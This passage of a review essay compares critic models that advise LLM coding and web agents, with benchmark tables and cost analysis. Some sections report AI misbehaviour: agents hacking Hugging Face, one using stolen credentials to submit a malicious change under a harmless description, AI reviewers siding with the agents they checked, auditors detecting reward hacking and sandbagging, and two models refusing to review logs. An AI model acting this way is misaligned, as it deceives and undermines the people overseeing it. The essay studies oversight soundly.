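Detailed comments worked better than high-level ones, but much of the final code then came from the critic. On a sample of 50 issues with a comment every five steps, the explorer solved 32 issues with detailed comments and 22 with high-level ones. On average, 32% of the lines in the submitted patch came directly from the critic's comments when they were detailed, compared with 1% when they were high-level.

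In one Django issue, Opus wrote out the faulty function and its replacement, and the explorer solved the issue by copying the replacement. In an issue from the documentation tool Sphinx, Opus suggested either changing the existing classes or adding a new one. The explorer added a new class, which the correct fix did not have, wrote 46 lines around it and failed.

A gain from copying the critic's fix shows that the critic could write the fix, but it is little evidence of how well the critic checks another agent's work. Opus could have solved many of these issues itself, since Vals AI lists its score alone as 78.2%. By that rough comparison, Qwen3-32B with detailed advice solved about half as many issues as Opus would have solved alone.

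Opus may also have memorized some of the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, the version before the one used as the critic here, reproduced one four-line fix along with the file name and a comment in the code. If the critic helped by giving the explorer memorized fixes, that help would not carry over to new problems.

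But copying does not account for the whole gain. Qwen3-32B gained 18 points from high-level advice while copying almost nothing, and detailed advice added another 14. Even high-level advice can reveal part of a solution, since telling an explorer that it has misidentified the problem narrows the search. The results for the small trained critics are better evidence of checking, because a 4B model is unlikely to have solved many issues that o3-mini failed to solve. However, the training tasks came from the same code repositories as the test, so the small critics may have learned something about that code.

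Training a small critic to give detailed comments brought no benefit. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues trained another 8B critic on Opus's detailed comments, and it did worse than the high-level one by 1.2 points with Qwen3-32B and 0.6 points with Qwen3-Next-80B. Those differences are six and three issues out of 500, too few to show that high-level training is better.

Training can even push a critic toward solving the task. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, rewarded a critic only for the explorer's final success. At a random point in a run, the critic writes 16 different comments. The explorer continues from each one, and training makes the comments that led to success more likely. If *q* is the chance of success after a comment, the comment's expected reward is

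1 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = *q*.

A useful hint that leaves the explorer some work might have a *q* of 0.7, while a complete, correct solution that the explorer always copies has a *q* of 1, the maximum. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic on mathematics problems, it increasingly wrote out solutions after a few hundred training steps.

The incentive is weaker when the explorer first has to gather information, because the critic cannot know the answer in advance. But the critic can still supply the answer once the explorer has the information. In an example from DeepDive, a web search benchmark, the explorer had found the title of the paper it was looking for. The trained critic told it to return that title as the final answer, and the run succeeded. An untrained critic sent the explorer to check further details, and the explorer ran out of budget. The trained critic's comment contained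 the answer, but the explorer had already found it, so the critic mainly helped by recognizing when to stop.

What the critic should say also depends on the explorer's weakness. On DeepDive, Qwen3-4B tended to stop too early and gained most from specific suggestions for another search. The larger Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching and gained most when the critic told it to answer. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) found a similar contrast with an advisor that writes its advice before the run begins. On WebShop, Qwen3-4B benefited from advice that gave the required size and colour as exact buttons to click, and the full system raised its success rate from 3.8% to 23.2%. For a much stronger financial research agent, the most useful parts of the advice included reminders based on its past mistakes.

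### Advice that goes nowhere

The critic in *Steer, Don't Solve* can read its earlier comments, but the harness does not track whether the explorer acted on them. On one Django issue, the critic commented 13 times. At steps 60 and 100, it reported that the explorer was stuck viewing the same code and pointed it to the same function, but by then the explorer had stopped acting on the advice.

An explorer with a strong plan may not change it when given advice. In *Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (2026), specialist models advised an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks. In the 12 rounds where their advice differed from the agent's plan, the agent partly adopted the advice twice and kept its own plan ten times. The advice it adopted contained specific knowledge.

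Other explorers give in too easily. *XYEval* (2026) tested agents on tasks where the user's suggestion was misleading. In failed runs, the agents usually accepted the suggestion almost immediately, and some later treated it as their own idea. In successful runs, they mostly resisted at first and then found evidence against it. This is a reason for a harness to screen advice before the explorer sees it and to check afterwards what the explorer did with it, and *Opera* does both.

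### One note from start to finish

Mei and colleagues' *Opera* treats each correction as a note with a fixed criterion for when the problem counts as solved. One example comes from the web browser qutebrowser. When a command could not start, the browser had to report that it "failed to start" and, except on Windows, add a hint that the command must exist and be executable. The note went through these stages.

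1. **Trigger.** The critic reviews the run every five turns, or every ten on longer tasks. It also does so when the explorer repeats itself, runs into errors, makes no visible progress, claims to be finished or submits. At turn 6, the explorer attached the new message to the wrong type of error, one for failed writes. A review followed.
2. **Diagnosis.** The critic must either let the run continue or choose one of nine types of problem. It chose an unmet requirement, cited the faulty lines and asked the explorer to move the message to the correct error type. The criterion was that a nonexistent command must produce the new message and the hint.
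3. **Admission audit.** A separate call to the critic's model checks that the evidence supports the diagnosis, that the correction is necessary and that the proposed check can settle the matter. It can accept or reject the note but not rewrite it. It accepted this one.
4. **Delivery.** The harness inserted the note before the explorer's next turn. Only one note can be open at a time, so the explorer never receives competing corrections.
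5. **Adherence.** Simple rules check whether the explorer has attempted the correction. At turn 16, it moved the message to the correct error type.
6. **Resolution.** A test then showed that the hint was still missing. The new code looked for an exact error text, but the real text began with an extra word. At turn 28, the critic updated its advice and left the criterion unchanged. The explorer corrected the comparison at turn 30.
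7. **Release audit.** The next test printed the full message. At turn 35, a second audit accepted that output as evidence, and the harness closed the note and removed it from the explorer's context.

The explorer had failed this task in all three runs without a critic. If the harness had closed the note as soon as the explorer followed the advice, the hint would still have been missing.

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents acted on criticism and how often this fixed the answer, using 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In one design, a reviewer passed its criticism to a solver. In the other, three agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. The reviewer's warnings pointed to real errors 86% of the time, compared with 64% in the discussion. But its useful criticism changed the next answer only 34% of the time, compared with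 94% in the discussion. Criticism led to a repair 5% of the time with the reviewer and 29% in the discussion, so most changed answers were still wrong. Forcing the solver to acknowledge the criticism lowered accuracy.

Explorers guided by *Opera* show the same gap. Qwen3.5-9B and Muse Glimmer-30B were about equally likely to edit code within three turns of a note, so a harness that counted edits would have rated them about the same. But Muse eventually resolved most of its notes, whereas Qwen resolved only about half of those on its two most important types of problem.

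The critic can also block the explorer from finishing. If it has a valid objection, its note replaces the explorer's attempt to finish and the run continues. In another qutebrowser task, the explorer was about to finish after testing only internal tables. After the critic's note, it tested the public function, which worked. The note did not lead to any change in the code, so it cannot have caused the success. All six published case studies are successes, so they help explain the method but cannot show how often it works.

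### How much the notes and audits add

Mei and colleagues compared *Opera* with four other critics: SWE-PRM; SWE-Search, which scores the last action; LLM-as-verifier, which gives the candidate solution an overall score; and Agentic Rubrics, which checks the solution against a list of requirements. The explorer was Qwen3.8-27B, and the critic model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the mean resolve rate and the standard deviation between runs, both in percent, on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, 100 from SWE-bench Pro and 113 from DeepSWE.

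| Critic | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 ± 1.7 | 75.3 ± 1.2 | 32.4 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-PRM | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 77.7 ± 2.5 | 36.6 ± 3.1 |
| SWE-Search | 70.0 ± 4.7 | 77.3 ± 3.8 | 38.6 ± 4.4 |
| LLM-as-verifier | 71.2 ± 2.6 | 78.7 ± 2.3 | 38.9 ± 2.3 |
| Agentic Rubrics | 71.9 ± 4.5 | 78.3 ± 3.2 | 39.5 ± 2.8 |
| Opera | 73.8 ± 2.3 | 79.3 ± 3.5 | 41.3 ± 3.1 |
| Opera without audits | 68.5 ± 2.2 | 78.3 ± 2.1 | 36.9 ± 1.8 |

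Opera solved about seven more tasks than the lone explorer on Terminal-Bench and ten more on DeepSWE. Both gains are large compared with the spread between runs, but the gain of four tasks on SWE-bench Pro is less certain. Opera leads the best of the other critics by at most two points, which is well within the spread, so the table does not show that Opera is the best critic.

The audits had the clearest effect. Removing them eliminated about two thirds of the gain on Terminal-Bench and half of it on DeepSWE, where it fell from 8.9 to 4.5 points. Opera then performed about as well as SWE-PRM, which suggests that typed diagnoses and persistent notes add little without screening. The auditor is the same model as the critic, so a model can apparently catch some of its own bad advice when given a separate prompt to check it. Because the experiment removed both audits at once, it cannot show whether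 rejecting bad notes or preventing early closure mattered more.

The exact list of problem types seems less important. About 80% of the notes to Qwen3.8-27B concerned how it was editing the code. When Mei and colleagues allowed only the problem types about editing, the scores were 71.9%, 79.0% and 40.1%, compared with 70.2%, 78.3% and 39.5% when they allowed only the others. Either half of the list kept more than half of the gain on every benchmark, perhaps because the critic can describe the same fault in several ways. Mei and colleagues did not test free-form comments with the audits left in place.

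Runs that began with a note about an edit did better than expected for all four explorers in the study. Runs that began with a note about a misread error message did slightly worse than expected for three of them. This fits the idea that suggesting a change helps more than only reinterpreting the evidence. But the critic chose each note to suit the run, so the runs may have differed from the start.

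The choice of benchmarks affects how far to trust these gains. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, for example because the hidden tests require details missing from the task description. Mei and colleagues used that audit to correct tasks before drawing their sample of 100. DeepSWE is the better test of whether a critic merely remembers the answer because, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, its authors wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects.

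Even on new tasks, a stronger critic may be doing part of the explorer's work. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% and Qwen3.8-27B at 86.0%. Opera also calls for more detail than the high-level prompt in *Steer, Don't Solve* allows. In one case study, the explorer had used an option that its search tool did not support and had hidden the error message. The critic supplied a working command, which the explorer ran unchanged to find the right file. The critic usefully caught the mistake, but it also did some of the explorer's work. Mei and colleagues did not measure how much of the final code came from the critic's notes.

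### The same model as critic

On DeepSWE, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each gained 6.2 points, or only seven tasks, when they acted as their own critics. This was at least as much as they gained with Claude as the critic. Because the explorer and critic were the same model, the gain cannot come from a stronger critic and must come from the extra reviews, the audits or the additional computation. Mei and colleagues did not give the lone explorer the same amount of computation, for instance by letting it make a second attempt.

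The harness delivered only about a third of the notes these self-critics proposed. It discarded nearly half before the audit, mostly because the critic had raised a new problem while an earlier note was still open. Ordinary code enforces that rule, so self-critique works partly because the harness limits how much the critic can say.

Self-critique did little for the weakest explorer, Qwen3.5-9B. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro, it gained at most 2.7 points from its own notes but at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol's. It probably could not detect its own mistakes. On DeepSWE, it solved no tasks with any critic, so even good advice did not help Qwen3.5-9B when it could not carry that advice out.

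This complicates the prediction from human pairs that weak explorers gain most. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic, explorers that left more tasks unsolved generally gained more, but only if they could use the advice. Stronger explorers turned more of their failures into successes (higher *r*) but also lost more of the tasks they would otherwise have solved (higher *d*). Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger models act on notes more readily, whether the notes are right or wrong. If so, screening the notes matters most for the strongest explorers.

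Mei and colleagues counted a task as a rescue only if the explorer had never solved it alone, and as a regression only if the explorer had always solved it alone. This excludes many but not all of the changes that would appear by chance when comparing a single pair of runs.

### Corrections as training data

Mei and colleagues also used critic-guided runs to train an explorer that works without a critic. Qwen3.5-9B was the explorer and Qwen3.8-27B the critic. They chose 67 SWE-bench Pro tasks that the explorer, working alone, had solved at most once in three runs, and kept the runs in which it succeeded with the critic. They then removed the notes and rewrote each diagnosis as the explorer's own reasoning, so that it would learn to detect the fault on its own. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen3.5-9B on runs in which Qwen3.8-27B solved the same tasks alone. The table shows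 the percentage of tasks resolved without a critic.

| Training data for Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Pro, new repositories | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 23.6 |
| Its own runs, guided by the critic | 38.9 | 25.8 |
| Runs by Qwen3.8-27B | 39.5 | 7.9 |

Training on either the stronger model's runs or the explorer's own guided runs raised the score on new repositories by about ten points, but the stronger model's runs ruined performance on Terminal-Bench, which uses a different harness. Mei and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to whose actions the data contain. Imitating another model changes the explorer more than training on its own guided runs does, and pulls it away from habits that worked elsewhere.

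The experiment does not show how much the explorer learned from the critic's diagnoses. The diagnoses appeared in only 4.9% of the turns, and training on the explorer's own successful runs might have helped without them. A comparison with the same guided runs without the diagnoses would separate the two effects.

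## Which model should be the critic, and can its lessons be trained into the explorer

A critic can improve a run only if it contributes something the explorer lacks, such as knowledge, a context free of the explorer's assumptions, tools that return new evidence, or practice in recognising typical mistakes. *Opera* gained even from self-critique, so the critic doesn't have to know more than the explorer.

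| Critic | What it can add | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in a separate call | A fresh context | It makes the same mistakes as the explorer |
| A stronger or different model | Knowledge, and perhaps different mistakes | It rejects sound work or solves the task itself |
| A small model trained to criticise | Practice with typical errors | The training may not carry over to other tasks |

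Tools can help all three. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges on tasks involving web search, file systems, databases and office software. Judges that could use tools in the environment consistently beat judges built on the same model without tools, and weaker models with tools did about as well as leading models without them. In the online shop example, a critic that could run the tests would not need the explorer to rerun the one that crashed.

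### Shared blind spots

Two critics can be equally accurate overall and still catch very different numbers of errors. Suppose an explorer takes 1,000 steps and gets 100 wrong, and two critics each review every step and misjudge 300. The first critic's mistakes are independent of the explorer's, so it misjudges 30% of the sound steps and 30% of the wrong ones, missing 30 errors. The second critic struggles with the same things as the explorer, and it misses 70 errors and misjudges 230 sound steps.

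Adding another reviewer would widen the gap. A reviewer whose mistakes were independent of both the explorer's and the first critic's would miss about 30% of the remaining 30 errors, leaving nine. Another copy of the second critic might miss nearly all of the 70 errors that the second critic missed.

Real models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors overlapped strongly among the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so switching to another company's model does not guarantee independent mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favour models whose mistakes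 resemble their own. Both studies relied largely on questions with fixed answers, so neither shows what share of an agent's wrong steps a similar critic would miss.

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the evaluation organisation METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts of long agent runs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that these reviewers "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" they were reviewing. They also missed data and invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

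In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The first reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer then made the analysis worse by suggesting that, since other agents had approved the change, the first might have overstated the problem.

Shared training is one possible explanation, since about 5% of the attacking agents were also GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly all the others ran an unreleased OpenAI model. But reading an agent's long justification for its actions might sway any reviewer. METR did not try a reviewer from another company, so we can't tell which explanation is right. If the justifications were the problem, hiding the explorer's reasoning from the critic could help more than changing the critic's model.

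### Can a model correct itself?

In 2023, models seemed unable to correct their own reasoning without help. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review and revise their answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Some earlier successes had depended on using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, which an agent doing real tasks cannot do.

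The problem persists with newer models. Polezhaev and colleagues tested untrained critics alongside the small critic they trained on task outcomes. The explorer could call the critic as a tool up to three times per run. The table gives success rates, in percent, on 200 MuSiQue questions for which the explorer had to find the evidence in 20 supplied passages.

| Explorer | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B | Untrained Kimi K3 | Trained Qwen3-4B |
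|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 41.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |

When a copy of the same model acted as the critic, Kimi K3's score fell by eight points and Qwen3-4B's rose by less than two. On other tasks, self-critique raised Qwen3-4B's score from 10.4% to 16.1% for Wikipedia search but lowered it from 23.8% to 20.2% for ALFWorld.

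The context limit may have contributed to Kimi K3's loss. These runs allowed only 8,192 tokens, and every comment used some of them. Kimi K3 also did worse alone than the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, so the set-up may not have suited it.

Self-critique remains unreliable when the model has no help, and the help that designers provide has changed most since 2023. *Opera*'s self-critics could read test output, and the harness screened their notes. A later experiment in this section shows that a model can also learn from reviewing its own runs if the reviewing copy can see the reference solution.

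### Stronger models and false alarms

Kimi K3's advice helped the two explorers that did worst alone and hurt the two that did best. This fits the prediction from human pairs that weak partners gain most, but a strong critic's effect also varied by task. With Qwen3.8-27B as the explorer, Kimi K3 raised success on simulated retail customer service from 50.3% to 59.7% but lowered it on airline customer service from 74.4% to 62.5%. The airline test had only 20 tasks, although Polezhaev and colleagues ran each one eight times.

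False alarms can explain how a strong critic does harm. In *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic checked each customer-service action before it ran, and the explorer had to revise any action the critic rejected. The explorer was Qwen3-32B, and the table gives the share of tasks it solved in one run and in all four runs.

| Critic | One run | All four runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
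| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17.9% | 6.3% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 30.4% | 19.5% |

All three large critics lowered both measures. GPT-4.1 rejected about two thirds of the sound actions it reviewed (46.8% of all actions were sound but rejected, and 24.0% were sound and accepted). The small trained critics rejected only 15% to 18% of sound actions and caught about as many faulty ones. They did not raise success in a single run, but they made the explorer more consistent, which matters in customer service because an agent cannot take back a wrong refund.

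Studies of AI auditors, which read finished transcripts and look for misconduct, give a better idea of how reliable strong models are as checkers. METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, and tested auditors on the part that people had reviewed. The auditors looked for reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The best auditors caught 80% to 90% of the misconduct at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs.

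Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other capable models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson leave for later work the question of whether models judge others from the same company leniently.

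Because most runs are honest, even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If one run in 100 involves cheating, 10,000 runs contain 100 dishonest ones. An auditor that catches 90 of them also flags 495 honest runs, so about 85% of its alarms are false. A critic that reviews every step with the same false-alarm rate would raise an average of five false alarms in a sound run of 100 steps. An auditor's false alarm takes a person some time to read, whereas a false alarm from a critic can make the run fail.

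The detection rates may also be lower in real use. In most of the sandbagging examples, researchers had told the model to sabotage its work and then edited that instruction out of its reasoning. METR warns that these cases are often obvious.

Auditors needed to see the agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging, but seeing it made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code. Honest mistakes probably leave traces too, so a critic looking for them may lose little by reading only the explorer's actions and their results. It would also be less exposed to the explorer's justifications.

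### A small model trained to criticise

A small critic can outperform a much larger one if its training gives it information the larger one lacks. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a critic based on Llama-3-8B for a system called Critique-Guided Improvement.

At each step, the explorer proposes five actions. The critic judges whether each one contributes to the task, is possible and avoids wasted effort, then grades it and suggests an improvement. The explorer reads all five critiques and writes the action that the harness carries out.

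GPT-4 wrote the training critiques by comparing the explorer's actions with an expert's solution. Yang and colleagues kept only the critiques from runs that succeeded. The trained critic does not see the expert's solution when it critiques the explorer, but it learned from critiques that GPT-4 wrote with the solution available.

The table gives average scores out of 100 on WebShop, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a text-based game about crafting Minecraft items. The explorer was also Llama-3-8B, first as released and then fine-tuned on expert runs.

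| Critic | Explorer as released | Explorer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| The explorer's own model | 10.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 54.0 |
| Trained model that only scores actions | 23.6 | 56.1 |
| Trained 8B critic | 61.4 | 62.2 |

The trained 8B critic added 49 points to the original explorer's score, while GPT-4o as critic added 20. The 8B model's training covered the same three environments as the test, so this result does not show that it is generally a better critic than GPT-4o. According to the paper, 350 training tasks for ScienceWorld came from the test set. If any of them were among the 200 evaluation tasks, the critic's ScienceWorld score is too high.

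Fine-tuning the explorer cut the critic's contribution to about 11 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models use critiques poorly. On WebShop, however, the fine-tuned explorer also left less to correct. It scored 76.1 alone, and every critic lowered that score.

Polezhaev and colleagues trained their critic only on runs by Qwen3-4B, but it raised all four explorers' MuSiQue scores by 9 to 25 points. Some of this gain may come from the short context. A critic that tells the explorer to stop searching and answer keeps it from running out of room, which would help almost any explorer.

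The benefit was smaller on other tasks. When the three larger explorers searched Wikipedia instead of the supplied passages, they gained 0.8 to 6.2 points. On DeepDive, a critic trained on supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score from 48.8% to 44.5%, while one trained with Wikipedia search raised it to 49.8%. A critic therefore seems to help more when it is trained under conditions close to those it will work in.

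This experiment also tested whether an explorer can decide when to ask for help. Explorers that asked usually did so only once. Runs with advice succeeded more often than runs of the same tasks without a critic, in all six combinations of explorer and task. But the explorer chose when to ask, so the runs with advice may have differed in other ways. In some settings, calling the critic at fixed or random points worked better than letting the explorer choose.

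A separate critic is particularly useful when the explorer is a commercial model whose weights the designer cannot change. *Asymmetric Actor-Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a proprietary explorer with a small open critic in customer conversations, where a failed attempt cannot be restarted. The researchers generate training data for the critic and leave the explorer unchanged. The pair beat strong single agents on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and on UserBench. The researchers also report that small open critics matched or surpassed larger proprietary ones, and that fine-tuning the critic improved the results further.

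### Training the explorer instead

If a small model can learn to recognise an explorer's mistakes, the explorer might learn to avoid them, and then it would not need a critic in every run. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic only to prepare training data.

1. The explorer attempts the training tasks.
2. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, reviews every action. It can see information hidden from the explorer, such as the reference solution.
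3. For each wrong action, the expert explains the mistake and writes the action the explorer should have taken.
4. Training shows the explorer its own mistake, followed by a message that the action was wrong. The explorer learns to produce the explanation and then the correct action.

After training, the explorer works alone, and the harness doesn't prompt it to review its own work. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with this method and with training on the corrected actions alone.

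| Explorer | τ²-Bench: untrained | Actions only | With critiques | WebShop: untrained | Actions only | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 54.6 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 52.1 | 42.1 | 59.2 | 62.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 53.1 | 59.6 | 61.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 60.3 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 58.9 |

Adding the critiques helped in all eight comparisons, by 8.4 points on average. Nemotron's 27-point gain on WebShop raises that average considerably; the other seven gains average 5.6 points. The explanations seem to matter more than the corrections. Explorers that learned only to explain their mistakes, without seeing the corrected actions, did better in all eight cases than explorers that saw their mistakes followed only by the corrections.

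On τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B also simulated the customer and judged part of the result, so explorers trained on its critiques may have learned to suit that model. This cannot explain the gains on WebShop, where the score depends on whether the purchased item meets the customer's requirements.

When Gemma 4 31B learned from critiques of its own runs, it gained 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop. Unlike in the unaided self-correction of 2023, the reviewing copy could see hidden information about the task. The value of a critique depends heavily on what its writer knows. For the three smaller explorers, withholding the hidden information from the expert reduced success on τ²-Bench by an average of 7.5 points. Gemma 4 E2B fell to 34.2%, slightly below the 35.9% it reached with corrected actions from a fully informed expert.

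Copying complete runs by the expert was less reliable. On WebShop, it reduced the smaller explorers to between 15% and 19%, because they learned to keep searching without buying anything. *Opera*'s training experiment showed a similar problem with runs by a stronger model.

Unlike Zeng and colleagues, Saeidi and colleagues tested their trained explorer with a critic. They trained the critic on actions that other models had labelled with access to reference solutions where available, then trained the explorer on successful runs that the critic had supervised. All the training tasks involved retail. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in all four runs.

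| Tasks | 4B: untrained | Trained, alone | Trained, with critic | 8B: untrained | Trained, alone | Trained, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 6.1 | 16.5 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Airline | 24.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Telecom | 11.1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 27.8 |
| Telehealth | 10.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 |

On retail tasks, the trained explorers were more consistent without the critic. On other tasks, the results were mixed. The critic's largest benefit was three more tasks out of 18, with the 8B explorer on telecom tasks. Training also halved the 4B explorer's score on airline tasks.

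Part of the improvement on retail tasks came from training on successful runs. The 4B and 8B explorers trained this way without a critic each solved 12.2% of the tasks in all four runs, so the critic's supervision added 4.3 points for the 4B explorer and 2.6 for the 8B one.

Polezhaev and colleagues found a larger benefit from adding a critic after training the explorer. They trained Qwen3-4B as an explorer on MuSiQue until it stopped improving, which raised its success rate from 21.6% to 49.7%. Training only a critic had raised it to 46.9%. They then trained a new critic on the improved explorer's runs, and the pair reached 63.6%.

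The results of the two experiments may differ because the critics had different mistakes left to correct. The explorer in *CAST* had learned from runs that the same critic had already supervised, so the critic had little new to offer. The second MuSiQue critic learned from the trained explorer's own runs, including its remaining failures. If this explanation is right, a designer who trains the explorer should also retrain the critic, or the critic will keep looking for mistakes the explorer no longer makes.

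## Whether the gain survives an equal budget

Most of the experiments so far compare an explorer that has a critic with the same explorer alone. The pair uses more computation, so it could win even if the criticism were worthless. In a fair test, the alternative to the pair would have the same budget and could spend it in any of these ways:

- The lone explorer runs for longer, with a higher limit on steps or reasoning.
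- The lone explorer makes several attempts from scratch, and a test, a vote or a judge picks one. The cost of picking counts toward the budget.
- A stronger model takes over as explorer. Prices per token differ between models, so this comparison should use money instead of tokens.

The critic is worth its cost if the pair beats the best of these. None of the studies below tries all three.

### What a critic adds to the bill

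Suppose a run has 100 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the trajectory. The harness sends the explorer the whole trajectory again at every step, so the explorer reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last. In total it reads

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens.

A critic that reads the whole trajectory every five steps reads 5,000 tokens, then 10,000, and so on up to 100,000, which comes to

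5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1.05 million tokens.

The critic therefore adds 21% to the cost, not counting the two models' output. For the same money, an explorer working alone could run for about 110 steps instead of 100, or retry one task in five.

The table shows how this changes with the set-up. Costs are in millions of tokens at the explorer's full price.

| Set-up | Explorer | Critic | Change from explorer alone |
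|---|---|---|---|
| Critic reads everything every five steps | 5.05 | 1.05 | +21% |
| Critic reads everything at every step | 5.05 | 5.05 | +100% |
| Critic reads only the five newest steps each time | 5.05 | 0.10 | +2% |
| As in the first row, but the critic costs five times as much per token | 5.05 | 5.25 | +104% |
| As in the first row, but both models reread text at a tenth of the price | 0.60 | 0.20 | +33% |
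| As in the first row, but only the explorer rereads text at a tenth of the price | 0.60 | 1.05 | +176% |
| As in the first row, but the critic's advice ends the run at step 80 | 3.24 | 0.68 | −22% |

The two rows with cheap rereading reflect prompt caching, a discount on text at the start of a prompt if the model has processed that text recently. *FlowPlan* (2026) notes that caching can lower the price of rereading but not the number of tokens processed. The explorer benefits most because it has already read nearly everything in its prompt. A critic can't use the explorer's cache if it runs on a different model or if its prompt starts with its own instructions, and the critic's cache may expire between reviews.

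Shortening a run saves a lot because the cost of reading grows roughly with the square of the run's length. In this example, a critic saves enough to cover its own cost if it ends the run nine steps early. The small critic in *Steer, Don't Solve* lowered the total cost for one explorer by shortening its runs, and on ALFWorld, SAG's gated critic tripled the success rate with almost the same number of tokens. Extra spending cannot explain the gain in those two cases, although a stronger explorer might still have been better value.

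A critic that discusses each draft with the explorer can use many more tokens. In ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, the dialogue between programmer and reviewer, including the programmer's revisions, took up 59.4% of all tokens on average over 30 tasks, according to *Tokenomics* (2026). Splitting the reviewer into several agents increases token use further. In *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), a single agent used 3,667 tokens to write review comments on a code change, while a team built on the same method used 35,031.

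### More attempts instead of a critic

*Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) directly tests a critic against more attempts. It introduces a search method called DREAM, which for coding problems extends CodeTree, a system that writes a program, tries several ways to repair it, and uses each program's score to decide whether to continue from it or go back. In CodeTree, the score combines the share of visible tests passed with a critic's rating. The researchers ran DREAM with and without that rating at five levels of effort. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and the tokens generated per problem.

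| MBPP: no critic | MBPP: critic | Extra tokens | HumanEval: no critic | HumanEval: critic | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81.5%, 570 | 81.5%, 1,052 | 85% | 75.6%, 721 | 75.6%, 1,236 | 71% |
| 86.5%, 772 | 87.6%, 1,348 | 75% | 81.7%, 1,205 | 78.7%, 1,597 | 32% |
| 88.4%, 977 | 86.3%, 1,627 | 67% | 84.1%, 1,620 | 80.5%, 1,827 | 13% |
| 90.5%, 1,293 | 88.4%, 2,074 | 60% | 84.1%, 2,308 | 81.7%, 2,312 | 0.2% |
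| 90.2%, 2,082 | 90.7%, 2,620 | 26% | 87.8%, 4,553 | 87.2%, 4,833 | 6% |

Within a row, the critic changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +1.1 points. But the two entries in a row usually have different budgets, so comparing entries with similar token counts is fairer. With about 1,300 tokens on MBPP, the search solved 90.5% of the problems without the critic and 87.6% with it. With about 1,200 tokens on HumanEval, it solved 81.7% without the critic and 75.6% with it, a difference of ten problems. The researchers removed the critic from their final system.

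This critic could add little because it only rated programs that the harness had already tested. The result is weaker evidence about critics that explain faults, or about tasks without ready-made tests.

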